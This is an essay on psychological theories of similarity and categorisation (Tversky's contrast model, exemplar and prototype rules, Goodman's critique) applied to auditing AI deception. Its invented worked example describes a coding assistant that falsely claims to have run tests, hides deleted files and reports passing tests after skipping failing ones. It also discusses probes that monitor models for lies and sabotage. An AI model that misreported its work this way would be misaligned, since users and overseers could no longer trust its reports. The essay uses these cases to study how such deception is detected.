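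Tversky mainly challenged the assumption that similarity is symmetric. He used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, such as the USA and Mexico. He asked 69 students which of two phrasings they preferred for each pair, and in all 21 cases most of them made the less prominent country the subject. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, one group in each direction, and the average rating was reliably higher when the prominent country came second. In another experiment, people saw two letters flash on a screen and said whether they were the same. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people wrongly judged them the same 17.1% of the time if the standard for comparison was the containing letter, and 12.4% of the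 time if it was the simpler one.

The result for ratings has proved fragile. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, had 84 students rate the similarity of pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale, again with different people judging each direction. When each student rated only countries and animals, the averages for countries were 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other, and those for animals were 4.88 in both. The five country pairs taken from the original study also showed no asymmetry. Aguilar and Medin did eventually find an asymmetry in ratings when the same people judged both directions. People clearly care about the direction of a comparison, but it is much less certain that they think the degree of likeness changes with it.

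### The contrast model and the ratio model

In place of distance, Tversky proposed comparing sets of attributes. Let A be the attributes of a, and B those of b. Then A∩B contains the attributes they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The *contrast model* is

S(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here f measures how salient a set of attributes is, and in the simplest case it counts them. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more, and they can change with the task. Tversky derived the formula from conditions on how people rank pairs by similarity. One condition is that similarity rises when two things gain a shared attribute or lose a distinctive one. If the attributes of a block letter are its straight lines, E should therefore be more similar to F than to I.

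Asymmetry comes from α and β. When someone asks how similar a is to b, Tversky suggested, people focus on a, so its distinctive attributes count for more and α is larger than β. Suppose a white lie has three attributes (it is false, the speaker wants the listener to believe it, and the motive is kind). A typical lie shares the first two and has three more: it benefits the liar, harms the listener and hides some wrongdoing. Let each attribute count as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Then

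S(white lie, lie) = 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

S(lie, white lie) = 2 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

In general, subtracting one direction from the other gives

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

The asymmetry disappears if the two weights are equal or if neither thing has more distinctive attributes than the other. Otherwise, if α is larger than β, the less salient thing is more similar to the more salient one than the more salient one is to it.

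The contrast model's scores have no fixed range. The *ratio model* keeps them between 0 and 1:

S(a, b) = f(A∩B) ÷ [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)]

With α = β = 1, the denominator equals f(A∪B), so the score is f(A∩B) ÷ f(A∪B), the shared attributes divided by all the attributes in either set. This is *Jaccard overlap*, which is often used to measure how much two sets share, including the sets of latents that two inputs activate. The white lie and the typical lie have a Jaccard overlap of 2/6, or 0.33, in either direction. With the unequal weights used above, the ratio model gives 0.71 for the white lie compared with the lie and 0.56 for the reverse.

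The scores auditors use for labels also have this form. Let A be the inputs on which a feature is active and B the members of the labelled category, and let f count inputs. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives precision, the reverse gives recall, and setting both to one half gives F1. Precision and recall are therefore directed comparisons, while F1 and Jaccard overlap are symmetric. A feature that is active only on white lies might have perfect precision for "lie" and very low recall, and a single symmetric score would hide that the feature is narrower than the label rather than broader.

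### What cosine similarity cannot express

Researchers usually compare two lists of activations by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity stays the same when a and b are swapped. If a is a model's representation of "white lie" and b its representation of "lie", no cosine score can express the judgement that a white lie is more like a lie than a lie is like a white lie. Straight-line distance has the same limitation. Deciding whether a case belongs to a category requires comparing the case to the category, so the relevant measure here is how much a white lie resembles typical lies.

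A language model can compare representations asymmetrically, even though cosine similarity is symmetric. In its attention layers, for example, the model multiplies one token's activations by one learned matrix and the other token's by a different matrix before taking the dot product, so swapping the tokens generally changes the result. A cosine of 0.8 between two representations therefore doesn't show that the model treats the two concepts interchangeably.

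### Asymmetry in a spatial model

Defenders of geometric models replied that these models can account for asymmetric judgements if the judgements depend on something besides distance. Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that the dissimilarity of two points depends on both the distance between them and how crowded the space is around each. If crowding around the subject of the comparison counts for more than crowding around the other item, swapping the two can change their dissimilarity even though the distance stays the same.

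Nosofsky made a more general argument in 1991. He reviewed a model that Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, writes as

p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)]

where p is the measured proximity of i to j, s is a symmetric similarity, r and c are biases that belong to single items, and F is any increasing function. A bias might be a tendency to answer "tiger" rather than "leopard" because "tiger" is a more common word. The contrast model turns out to have the same form. If f is additive, then f(A−B) = f(A) − f(A∩B), and substituting this into the formula gives

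S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one object. The asymmetries that the contrast model predicts therefore don't rule out a spatial account of similarity, because a symmetric space with one or two extra numbers per item can also produce them. It would be evidence against both models if a were more like b than b is like a, b were more like c than c is like b, and c were more like a than a is like c.

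A single number per item may be enough to account for asymmetry. Johannesson multiplied a symmetric similarity by the ratio of the two items' prominences and fitted this to six people's ratings of 72 ordered pairs of countries. The average error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a purely symmetric model. But six people is a very small sample, and some of the improvement must come from the extra parameters. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002) offers a different kind of support. It reports asymmetries that were produced just by showing one member of a pair more often than the other, which seems unlikely to give a simple stimulus more attributes. This result doesn't refute Tversky, though, because he listed frequency and familiarity among the causes of salience.

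On balance, the geometric theorists seem to have the stronger case on this point. An auditor who needs a directional measure of similarity can keep a geometric score and add a term for each item's prominence, although someone would have to estimate those terms from people's judgements.

### The effect of the other options and of the question

In the contrast model, an attribute's weight can also change with the set of things being compared. "Real" is useless for sorting actual animals, but it becomes useful once the set includes mermaids and centaurs. Tversky called this usefulness the attribute's diagnostic value, and predicted that when it increases, the things that share the attribute will seem more similar. He tested this by asking two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria.

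| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

In his explanation, when Poland is in the set, people divide the countries by whether they are communist, which puts Austria with Sweden. When Norway is there instead, people group the Scandinavian countries together, which leaves Austria with Hungary. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was nine percentage points.

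A simpler explanation is vote-splitting, with Norway taking votes from Sweden and Poland taking votes from Hungary. This can't fully explain the result for Austria, because Sweden and Norway together got only 40%, nine points less than Sweden alone got when Poland was the third option. But in a group of 35, nine points is about three people. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found an average shift of 4.75%. They then had people rank all the options, which prevents vote-splitting, and the combined data showed no sign of an effect. An earlier ranking experiment by Medin and Kroll had found a small effect, with the predicted option winning in 55% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Vote-splitting also can't explain Tversky's finding that people rated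 neighbouring countries as more similar when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent, though that difference was only modestly significant.

So the set of options probably affects perceived similarity less than the original study suggested, but it clearly affects what people choose. In a test where a judge picks the odd passage out of a group, adding a near-copy of one passage can change which one is picked even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed. Scores from such tests are therefore comparable only if the researcher chooses the other passages in the same way each time.

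Judgments can also depend on whether people are asked about similarity or difference. The two ratings are usually near opposites, and for 21 pairs of countries their correlation was −0.98. But Tversky thought that people attend more to shared attributes when judging similarity and more to distinctive ones when judging difference. If so, a pair that people know a lot about could seem both more similar and more different than an obscure pair, because it has many attributes of both kinds. One group of 30 students chose the more similar of two pairs, and another 30 chose the more different. When the pairs were West and East Germany and Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second chose them as more different. If the two questions were exact opposites, the percentages for a pair would add up to 100. Over 20 such comparisons, the familiar pair's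 total averaged 113.5.

A judge asked whether two passages express the same concept may therefore reach a different verdict from one asked whether they differ. The risk seems greatest for long, detailed passages, which have many shared and distinctive attributes. Auditors could easily check for it by asking both questions about a sample of cases.

### Where the attributes come from

The contrast model needs a list of attributes to score similarity. *On the similarity of features* (1988) argues that people identify attributes by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance or apart from a context. For example, to call both China and North Korea "communist", someone must already have judged their political systems similar enough to share the word. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier criticized similarity on broader grounds.

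Tversky accepted part of this. He treated the list of attributes as the product of an earlier selection process, which his theory doesn't describe, and he noted that any test of the model also tests the chosen attributes. The lists are still informative. He had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, while 40 others listed the attributes of each vehicle. The correlation between the ratings and simple counts of shared and distinctive attributes was 0.72, and it rose to 0.87 when he took account of how many people had mentioned each attribute. The formula therefore does more than restate people's similarity ratings, since it predicted them from lists that other people had made.

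The circularity objection therefore seems right that the contrast model doesn't explain similarity in terms of something more basic. It seems too strong about prediction, because the model still shows how judgements about attributes relate to judgements about similarity. An auditor who lists the attributes of deception still needs a view of similarity, but the list makes that view easier to inspect and dispute.

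The formula may also need changing. In *Commonalities and Distinctions in Featural Stimulus Representations*, Navarro and Lee fitted several attribute-based models to similarity data for 16 nations. Both shared and distinctive attributes mattered, but the contrast model did not represent them well. Navarro and Lee preferred a version that, as Navarro (2002) explains in *Representing Stimulus Similarity*, treats each attribute as either a commonality or a distinction, but not both.

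### The contrast model as a network layer

Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, built the contrast model into a neural network. Networks learn through many small adjustments, which is difficult if an attribute is simply in a set or out of it. Their solution was to let the network learn a bank of attribute vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. An object with activations a has attribute k if the dot product a · vₖ is positive, and the size of the dot product measures how much of the attribute it has. In one version of the layer,

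f(A∩B) = sum of (a · vₖ)(b · vₖ) over the attributes that both objects have

f(A−B) = sum of a · vₖ over the attributes that only a has

Training sets θ, α and β along with the vectors. A *Tversky projection layer* uses this formula to compare an input with each of several learned prototypes. On the paper's interpretation, an ordinary linear layer also compares its input with prototypes, but by dot product, so one kind of layer can replace the other. Unlike a single linear layer, a single Tversky projection layer can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The linear layer fails for the same reason that no weighted sum separates Medin and Schaffer's six figures.

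Doumbouya and colleagues tested the layer in the image classifier ResNet-50 on NABirds, a dataset of bird species, and in the language model GPT-2 small on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. "Tied" means the model uses its token embeddings as its output prototypes.

| Test | Training | Ordinary layers | Tversky layers | Change in parameters |
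|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, accuracy | pretrained, only last layer trained | 36.0% | 44.9% | more |
| NABirds, accuracy | pretrained, all layers trained | 83.6% | 83.7% | more |
| NABirds, accuracy | from scratch | 61.3% | 65.7% | more |
| GPT-2, perplexity | from scratch, tied | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity | from scratch, untied | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |
| GPT-2, perplexity | pretrained, untied | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
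| GPT-2, perplexity | pretrained, tied | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |

The abstract's 24.7% gain on NABirds is relative and comes from the test in which only the last layer was trained. When the whole network was trained, the gain was 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the other layers can do whatever the new layer does. The new layer also had extra parameters in the image tests, so a nonlinear layer of the same size would have been a fairer comparison. The results for GPT-2 trained from scratch are more impressive, because perplexity fell while the model shrank. For the tied model, the abstract reports a 7.5% reduction in perplexity (7.8% in the version of *Tversky Neural Networks* for the 2026 ICLR conference). An ordinary pretrained model had the lowest perplexity overall, 19.99, but it started with a trained output layer, while the Tversky layer started from random values.

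In the trained networks, α was larger than β, so distinctive attributes of the input counted for more than those of the prototype, as Tversky had predicted for the subject of a comparison. But the networks learned this from bird labels and text, and accuracy and perplexity don't measure agreement with human similarity judgements. The results also don't show that ordinary models lack directed similarity, since a network of many layers can compute asymmetric functions even if each layer uses dot products. To test for this, a researcher could ask an ordinary model to make the same comparison in both directions and compare its answers with people's.

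## One case judged by three accounts

The prototype, exemplar and contrast accounts can disagree about a case even when nobody disputes the facts. The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. An auditor has eight reports that a coding assistant gave to its users, and has already decided which of them were deceptive. Each report has or lacks three attributes:

- F: the statement is false.
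- B: the assistant believes that it is false.
- I: the assistant means to mislead the user.

| Known reports | Number | F | B | I | Auditor's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | deception |
| misleading truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | deception |
| honest truth | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not deception |
| honest mistake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not deception |

In the lies, the assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran. In the misleading truth, it has deleted files outside the documents folder, and when a user asks whether it has deleted anything, it replies that the documents folder is untouched. In the honest mistake, it gives an out-of-date version number.

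In a ninth report, a user asks whether the new code works, and the assistant answers that every test it ran has passed. The answer is true and the assistant knows it, but it skipped the two tests it expected to fail, and it wants the user to think that the code works. The report is therefore (0, 0, 1), another misleading truth. The example assumes that the auditor can establish B and I, which is a lot to assume about a real model.

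### Distance from the two averages

Three of the four known deceptions are false, three are disbelieved and all four are meant to mislead, so their average is (0.75, 0.75, 1). The average of the four non-deceptions is (0.25, 0, 0). The squared distances from the new report are

to deception: (0 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.5625 + 0.5625 + 0 = 1.125

to non-deception: (0 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0)² + (1 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0 + 1 = 1.0625

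The new report is slightly closer to the non-deceptions, so under the prototype rule it is not deception. This result is awkward because it contradicts the auditor's label for the known misleading truth, which has exactly the same attributes.

This happens because lies outnumber misleading truths three to one in the examples, which pulls the average towards falsity. With two of each, the average would be (0.5, 0.5, 1), the new report's squared distance from it would be only 0.5, and the report would count as deception.

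Averaging attributes like these may also seem wrong, since no statement is 75% disbelieved. Medin and Schaffer make a similar point about colour, noting that people who have seen red examples and blue ones don't act as if they had seen purple ones. For such attributes, Medin and Schaffer use the most common value instead of the mean. The two prototypes are then (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The new report differs from the first on two attributes and from the second on one, so it still doesn't count as deception, and the margin is wider.

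### Similarity to each known report

For the exemplar account, let every mismatch contribute a factor of 0.3.

| Known reports | Attributes that differ from the new report | Similarity of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie | F, B | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |
| misleading truth | none | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| honest truth | I | 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| honest mistake | F, I | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

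The deceptions add up to 1.27 and the non-deceptions to 0.99. The probability of "deception" is 1.27 ÷ (1.27 + 0.99), or 0.56, so the exemplar rule gives the opposite result from the prototype rule on the same eight reports.

Most of the support for "deception" comes from the one known misleading truth. If the auditor had never seen it, the probability of deception would be 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.99), or 0.21. The verdict also depends on how harshly the auditor treats mismatches. If every factor is x, the deceptions total 1 + 3x² and the non-deceptions total 3x + x², so "deception" is the likelier answer only when x is below 0.5. At 0.6, its probability is 0.49.

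### Shared and distinctive attributes

The contrast model scores pairs, so the auditor has to choose what to compare the new report with. Suppose the choice is a typical lie and a typical honest truth, and that the new report goes with whichever scores higher. Let each attribute count as 1, with θ = 1 and α = 0.5. The new report shares I with the lie and has no attribute that the lie lacks, while the lie has F and B to itself. The new report shares nothing with the honest truth, and has I to itself. So

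S(new, lie) = 1 − 0.5 × 0 − β × 2 = 1 − 2β

S(new, honest truth) = 0 − 0.5 × 1 − β × 0 = −0.5

β sets how much weight to give the two features of a lie that the new report lacks. If β is 0.2, the lie scores 0.6 against −0.5, and the report is deception. If β is 1, the lie scores −1 against −0.5, and the report is not deception. The verdict changes at β = 0.75. A β of 0.2 fits Tversky's expectation that α is larger than β, but an auditor working through a checklist for lies might well give the missing features more weight.

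Even the wording of the list matters. The calculation treats falsity as an attribute and truth as the lack of one. Suppose the auditor instead lists "true", "believed true" and "not meant to mislead" as attributes in their own right. The new report then shares two attributes with the honest truth and one with the lie, and the scores are

S(new, lie) = 1 − 0.5 × 2 − β × 2 = −2β

S(new, honest truth) = 2 − 0.5 × 1 − β × 1 = 1.5 − β

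The honest truth now wins for any β. If the auditor keeps the original list but compares the new report with the known misleading truth instead of a lie, the score is 1 and deception wins for any β.

### The same rule with different weights

So far the prototype and exemplar calculations have treated the three attributes equally. Suppose the auditor keeps the prototype rule but doubles the weight of intent:

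to deception: 0.5625 + 0.5625 + 2 × 0 = 1.125

to non-deception: 0.0625 + 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.0625

The report is now clearly deception. Doubling was more than enough, since any weight above 1.0625 has the same effect.

In the exemplar model, a system that attends mainly to falsity might have factors of 0.1 for F and B and 0.9 for I. The totals then become

deception: 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 1 = 1.03

non-deception: 3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.79

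The probability of "deception" falls from 0.56 to 0.27 (1.03 ÷ 3.82). One known deception still matches the new report perfectly, but three honest truths, each 90% similar to the report, outweigh it. With the factors reversed (0.9 for F and B, 0.1 for I), the totals are 3.43 and 0.39, and the probability is 0.90.

Changing the rule, or the weights within it, can therefore change the verdict. If an auditor reports only that a case "resembles known deceptions", readers lack most of what they need to reproduce or dispute the judgement. The auditor should state the rule, the weights, and the attributes and examples they apply to.

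### Finding the weights

One way to get weights is to ask people. In 1981 the linguists Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of falsity, disbelief and intent to deceive, and asked American students and others at a Californian university whether the character had lied. In one story, Mary misleads John by telling the truth. He asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Across all eight stories, disbelief mattered most to the 67 respondents, then intent, then falsity.

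A ranking like this still doesn't settle the invented case. With weights of 3 for disbelief, 2 for intent and 1 for falsity, the report is 2.25 from the deception prototype and 2.0625 from the non-deception prototype, so it doesn't count as deception. Raising the weight on intent to 2.5 keeps the same ranking but increases the distance to the non-deception prototype to 2.5625, so the report counts as deception.

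The ranking also varies between languages. In *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, Adha (2020) put adapted versions of the stories to 102 Indonesian speakers and scored their answers from 1 (very sure it is not a lie) to 7 (very sure it is). The mistaken nurse, whose statement was false but sincere, scored 4.59. The misleading truth scored 3.22, and Adha's dissertation on the same data reports that 29 people called it a lie, 65 did not and eight couldn't say. The four stories with each attribute scored higher on average than the four without it, by 3.1 points for falsity, 1.4 for intent and 0.7 for disbelief. With these differences as weights, the prototype rule puts the new report 2.14 from deception and 1.59 from non-deception, so it classes the report as not deception. This is a rough use of the data, since an effect on a rating is not quite a weight on a distance, and 86% of the respondents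 had a degree. But it shows that an auditor could take weights from a named group of people instead of guessing them.

The more serious problem is that these studies asked about lying, and people may well think that Mary deceived John without lying to him. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, tested several kinds of true statement that imply something false, and participants gave only a couple of those kinds strong ratings as lies. Weights based on questions about lying therefore seem likely to understate how readily people would call a misleading truth deceptive.

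The wording of the answer options also affects whether people call a statement a lie. In *Lying, Fast and Slow*, Turri and Turri held disbelief and intent fixed and varied only whether the statement was false. People called it a lie 90% of the time when it was false and 59% of the time when it was true. In an earlier experiment, the options let people say that the speaker had tried to lie but hadn't succeeded, and only 10% called the true statement a lie. Wiegmann and colleagues objected to how the options were phrased, and with their own version 81% called it a lie. Taking a weight for falsity from this literature therefore requires deciding how the question should be asked.

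Another way to set the weights is to fit them to the labelled examples, but this works only if some examples have some of the attributes without the others. If the auditor had only the three lies and the three honest truths, F, B and I would always occur together. Any positive weights would then sort those six reports perfectly, so the auditor could not use the examples to choose between sets of weights. Yet the new report would be deception if intent outweighed the other two attributes combined, and not otherwise.

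Real probes have this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on contexts in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these contexts, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the probe could be tracking either. The experiment used a game in which the two can differ. At the model's final layer, probes trained on both truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 for truth, while those trained only on truthful contexts scored near zero, as they would if they tracked the prescribed answer. The remedy is to include examples that separate the attributes, and in the invented set the known misleading truth does this for intent.

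An auditor can also declare which attribute counts. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on using probes to catch sabotage, aims to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes are false. It excludes deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. In the example, only B counts, so the new report falls outside the target. One practical reason for this choice is that, as Smith and colleagues point out, it is presumably much easier to get a model to state falsehoods than to deceive strategically. A monitor with this target will miss misleading truths, but the definition makes that clear in advance.

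### If intent defines deception

Some people would reject the prototype rule's original verdict outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Nothing in it requires a false statement. One of the entry's examples is Bill Clinton's remark "There is no improper relationship", which he made in the present tense so that people would believe there had never been one. On the traditional definition of lying, which requires a statement that the speaker disbelieves, this kind of remark is not a lie. It is deception all the same, provided that it works. (Deceiving requires success, so if the user of the coding assistant isn't fooled, the assistant has only tried to deceive.)

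To someone who holds this view, it doesn't matter that the new report is true and that the assistant believes it. A similarity rule gives the same verdict if the auditor sets the weights of F and B to zero, which makes the distance to deception 0 and the distance to non-deception 1. But they didn't reach their verdict by measuring closeness, and they wouldn't change it if the auditor collected more lies.

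The eight labels suit this view, because intent is the only attribute that every known deception has and every known non-deception lacks. Some philosophers would dispute those labels because they hold that people can deceive by mistake. On their view, the assistant that gave an out-of-date version number in good faith deceived any user who believed it. They disagree with the auditor about which cases belong in the example set, and no choice of rule or weights would settle that disagreement.

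## Objections to founding concepts on similarity

People who think intent defines deception see little point in measuring how close a statement is to known deceptions. Many philosophers and psychologists likewise doubt that similarity defines concepts in general. Some of their objections show only that anyone who calls two things similar should say in what respect. Others suggest that, for certain labels, an auditor who collects examples that resemble known cases is testing for the wrong thing.

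### Everything resembles everything

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known attack on similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). His most general argument has four steps:

1. Two things are similar to the degree that they share attributes.
2. Every class of things, however arbitrary, gives its members an attribute in common, namely that of belonging to the class.
3. On this way of counting, any two things share exactly as many attributes as any other two.
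4. So no two things are more similar than any other two.

Step 3 follows from step 2 by arithmetic. In a universe of n things, any two things are both members of exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in or out of a class that contains the pair. If the universe contains only a lie, a white lie and a teapot, the lie and the teapot share two attributes (belonging to the class of those two, and to the class of all three), which is as many as the two lies share.

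The second step is the obvious one to reject. The philosopher David Lewis distinguished abundant attributes, which can be arbitrary, from sparse ones, and held that only sparse attributes make things similar. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* gives the example of a raven and a writing desk, which both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks but are no more alike as a result. This distinction blocks the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide which attributes are sparse, and a metaphysician might not count "meant to mislead" among them.

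Goodman objected to the more practical reply of counting only the important attributes, because importance changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Similarly, if one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid and a third holds water with a drop of red dye, the first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

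These examples seem right, but they only count against theories that leave the respects unstated. The generalized context model and the contrast model both specify the respects with weights, and replacing the pilot with a passenger just changes the weights. Goodman's other point is harder to answer. He argued that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once someone names the respect, because saying that two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilos only means that both weigh 20 kilos. He concluded that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled". This holds for a single yes-or-no attribute, but it is less convincing when several attributes count and each can match to some degree. Rosch and Mervis's vehicles shared hardly any attributes that could fill the blank. Even after the attributes are named, there is still a rule for adding up partial matches, and "similarity" is a reasonable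 name for the total.

Another of Goodman's examples uses three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. A feature's top passages could follow the same pattern if they covered a fraud trial (courts and money), a football club's debts (money and sport) and an athlete's appeal against a doping ban (sport and courts). A judge who compared the passages in pairs would find each pair alike, but the three share no theme that could serve as a label. High pairwise similarity is therefore weak evidence that a one-word label exists.

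### Whether the respects vary systematically

In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner tried to defend the use of similarity in psychology against Goodman's criticism. They accepted that the respects in which things are compared change, but argued that these changes are systematic, partly because of how people make comparisons. If so, a researcher can predict which respects will count.

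Much of the critics' evidence shows that similarity judgments vary with the setting and the person. People judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when the context was pets than when there was no context. A young child shown an object relies more on shape, and less on size or texture, when asked to find "another wug" than when asked to find "another one". A typical five-year-old says that a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, whereas an adult says that both hold water and give it back.

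Other evidence suggests that the comparison itself helps determine which features people use. In one experiment on whether two figures were the same, shared structure influenced people more when the figures appeared together than when one came a second earlier. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they pick out relations such as "revolves around" and ignore attributes such as "hot" and "yellow", though they might well mention that the sun is hot if asked to describe the solar system alone.

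This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is arbitrary, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a single similarity score for two passages, since the score will depend on the question and on who answers it. People agree fairly well about similarity, but Medin and colleagues anticipate that a critic could attribute this to a "hidden contract", in which experimenters and participants notice the same attributes because they share the same natural constraints. Shared constraints might also explain why two auditors agree about which passages are alike. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about how a model groups the passages, because the model may not have those constraints.

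### Theories that select the attributes

In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin used the problem of respects to argue for a different account of concepts. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilos, both can be dropped, and neither can hear well. The list of shared attributes is endless, so something other than similarity must select the ones that count. Murphy and Medin proposed that people select them using a theory of why members of the category have the attributes they do. On this *theory view*, people classify things much as a doctor diagnoses a patient, by choosing the category that best explains what they observe. Similarity is then at least as much a result of grouping things together as a reason for doing so.

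Biology provides good evidence that something must determine which attributes count towards similarity. The early numerical taxonomists tried to classify organisms without any theory, by giving equal weight to every legitimate biological trait. Bloch-Mullins (2018) recounts in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* that there seemed to be indefinitely many ways to divide an organism into traits, and that without a theory the taxonomists had no reason to prefer one. She also cites experiments by Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues, in which people sorting things into categories gave more weight to attributes that cause other attributes. But people also gave these attributes more weight when judging similarity, so the results don't show that people use theories instead of similarity.

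Bloch-Mullins thinks the theory view also has a gap, because a theory specifies which attributes to look for but not how much of them is enough. Suppose someone's theory of teenagers is that hormones make them roll their eyes and slam doors. If Jack rolls his eyes three times an hour and Jill once, the theory doesn't settle whether Jill is an eye-roller. Most experiments on the theory view don't address this problem because they describe attributes as simply present or absent. In one, participants learned about a kind of shrimp that has "high amounts" of a neurotransmitter, and they didn't have to decide what counted as high. When Michael Waldmann and colleagues instead gave body weight four values, from slightly underweight to anorexic, people's performance was sensitive to the degree.

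Her solution combines the two accounts. Causal knowledge, people's goals and the set of things they are considering determine which attributes matter, and similarity determines how far a case can differ from other members on each one. People can also compare causal relations themselves. For example, Jack is similar to other teenagers partly in how his age affects his hormones and how his hormones affect the doors.

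One objection is that experts can set the acceptable range from causal knowledge alone, as a doctor might define a dangerous blood pressure by the harm it does. Bloch-Mullins grants this, but replies that recognizing that members fall within a range already involves recognizing that they are similar. The reply seems weak, because "within the range" is just another way to fill in Goodman's blank. Her account is more persuasive where nobody has set a range, as is usual with deception. For example, the traditional definition of deception provides no threshold for deciding whether a model disbelieves a statement it gives a 30% chance of being true, and it is hard to see how to choose one without comparing the case with clearer ones.

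Similarity can also stop being the right basis for a category once researchers learn more. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, gives the example of a syndrome, which doctors define by a cluster of symptoms. Some patients are borderline because they only partly resemble the typical case. If researchers then discover an infection that causes the symptoms, they can define a disease and test for it. The patients' symptoms haven't changed, but a patient is now borderline only when the test is unclear, so the doubt is about the facts instead of the concept. Many labels for what models do, including deception, seem to be at the syndrome stage, and an auditor who looks for a mechanism hopes to define the behavior by its cause.

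### The coin and the pizza

If people classify by similarity, they should put an object in the category they think it resembles more. Lance Rips tried to show in 1989 that they sometimes don't. He asked people to imagine, for example, a round object whose diameter was halfway between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Quarters are nearly all the same size, while pizzas vary. One group decided which of the two the object was, another which it was more similar to, and a third which it was more typical of. Over a range of such pairs, 63% put the object in the variable category, such as pizzas, but 69% found it more similar to the fixed one, such as quarters. When asked about typicality, 54% chose the fixed category.

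The finding may be fragile. Hampton notes that when Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994, the two judgements differed only if people thought aloud as they classified the object. He also argues that the result would be compatible with similarity even if it held, because categories can differ in how much similarity they require. Suppose that quarters average 1 inch across with a standard deviation of 0.02 inches, pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and the object measures 3 inches. It is 2 inches from the average quarter and 9 from the average pizza, but those distances are 100 standard deviations for quarters and only three for pizzas, so "pizza" is the sensible answer.

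Rips could reply that only a theory of coins explains why their size matters so much. Hampton answers that people can learn how much a category varies just by looking at its members. In an experiment by Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak, people learned to recognise the work of two abstract painters, one more varied than the other. When new designs were equally distant from both painters' work, people assigned them more often to the more varied painter, and they needed no theory about the painters to do so.

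Hampton seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but the example still counts against the simplest similarity rule, nearest-mean classification, which puts the boundary between quarters and pizzas at 6.5 inches and so classifies the 3-inch object as a quarter. If a model's activations vary more over deceptive statements than over honest ones, a difference-of-means probe with its threshold at the midpoint will likewise tend to miss unusual deceptions.

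Rips and Allan Collins found another problem for averages in 1993. If a place has many days near 35 degrees Fahrenheit and many near 75, its average might be 55. People rated 55 as more similar to the place's temperatures as a whole, but thought a reading of 75 was more likely to have come from there. An exemplar model can explain the second judgement because it stores individual cases. A category with two distinct clusters may have an average that resembles none of its members.

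### The bird that became an insect

Rips's transformation studies are a more serious challenge because people's judgments of similarity and category membership differed in ways that variability cannot explain. In one story, a creature that resembled a bird changed to resemble an insect after contact with hazardous chemicals. People rated it as more similar to an insect and more typical of one, but as slightly more likely to be a bird. In another version, the change was a normal part of growing up, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. People rated the immature form as more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect.

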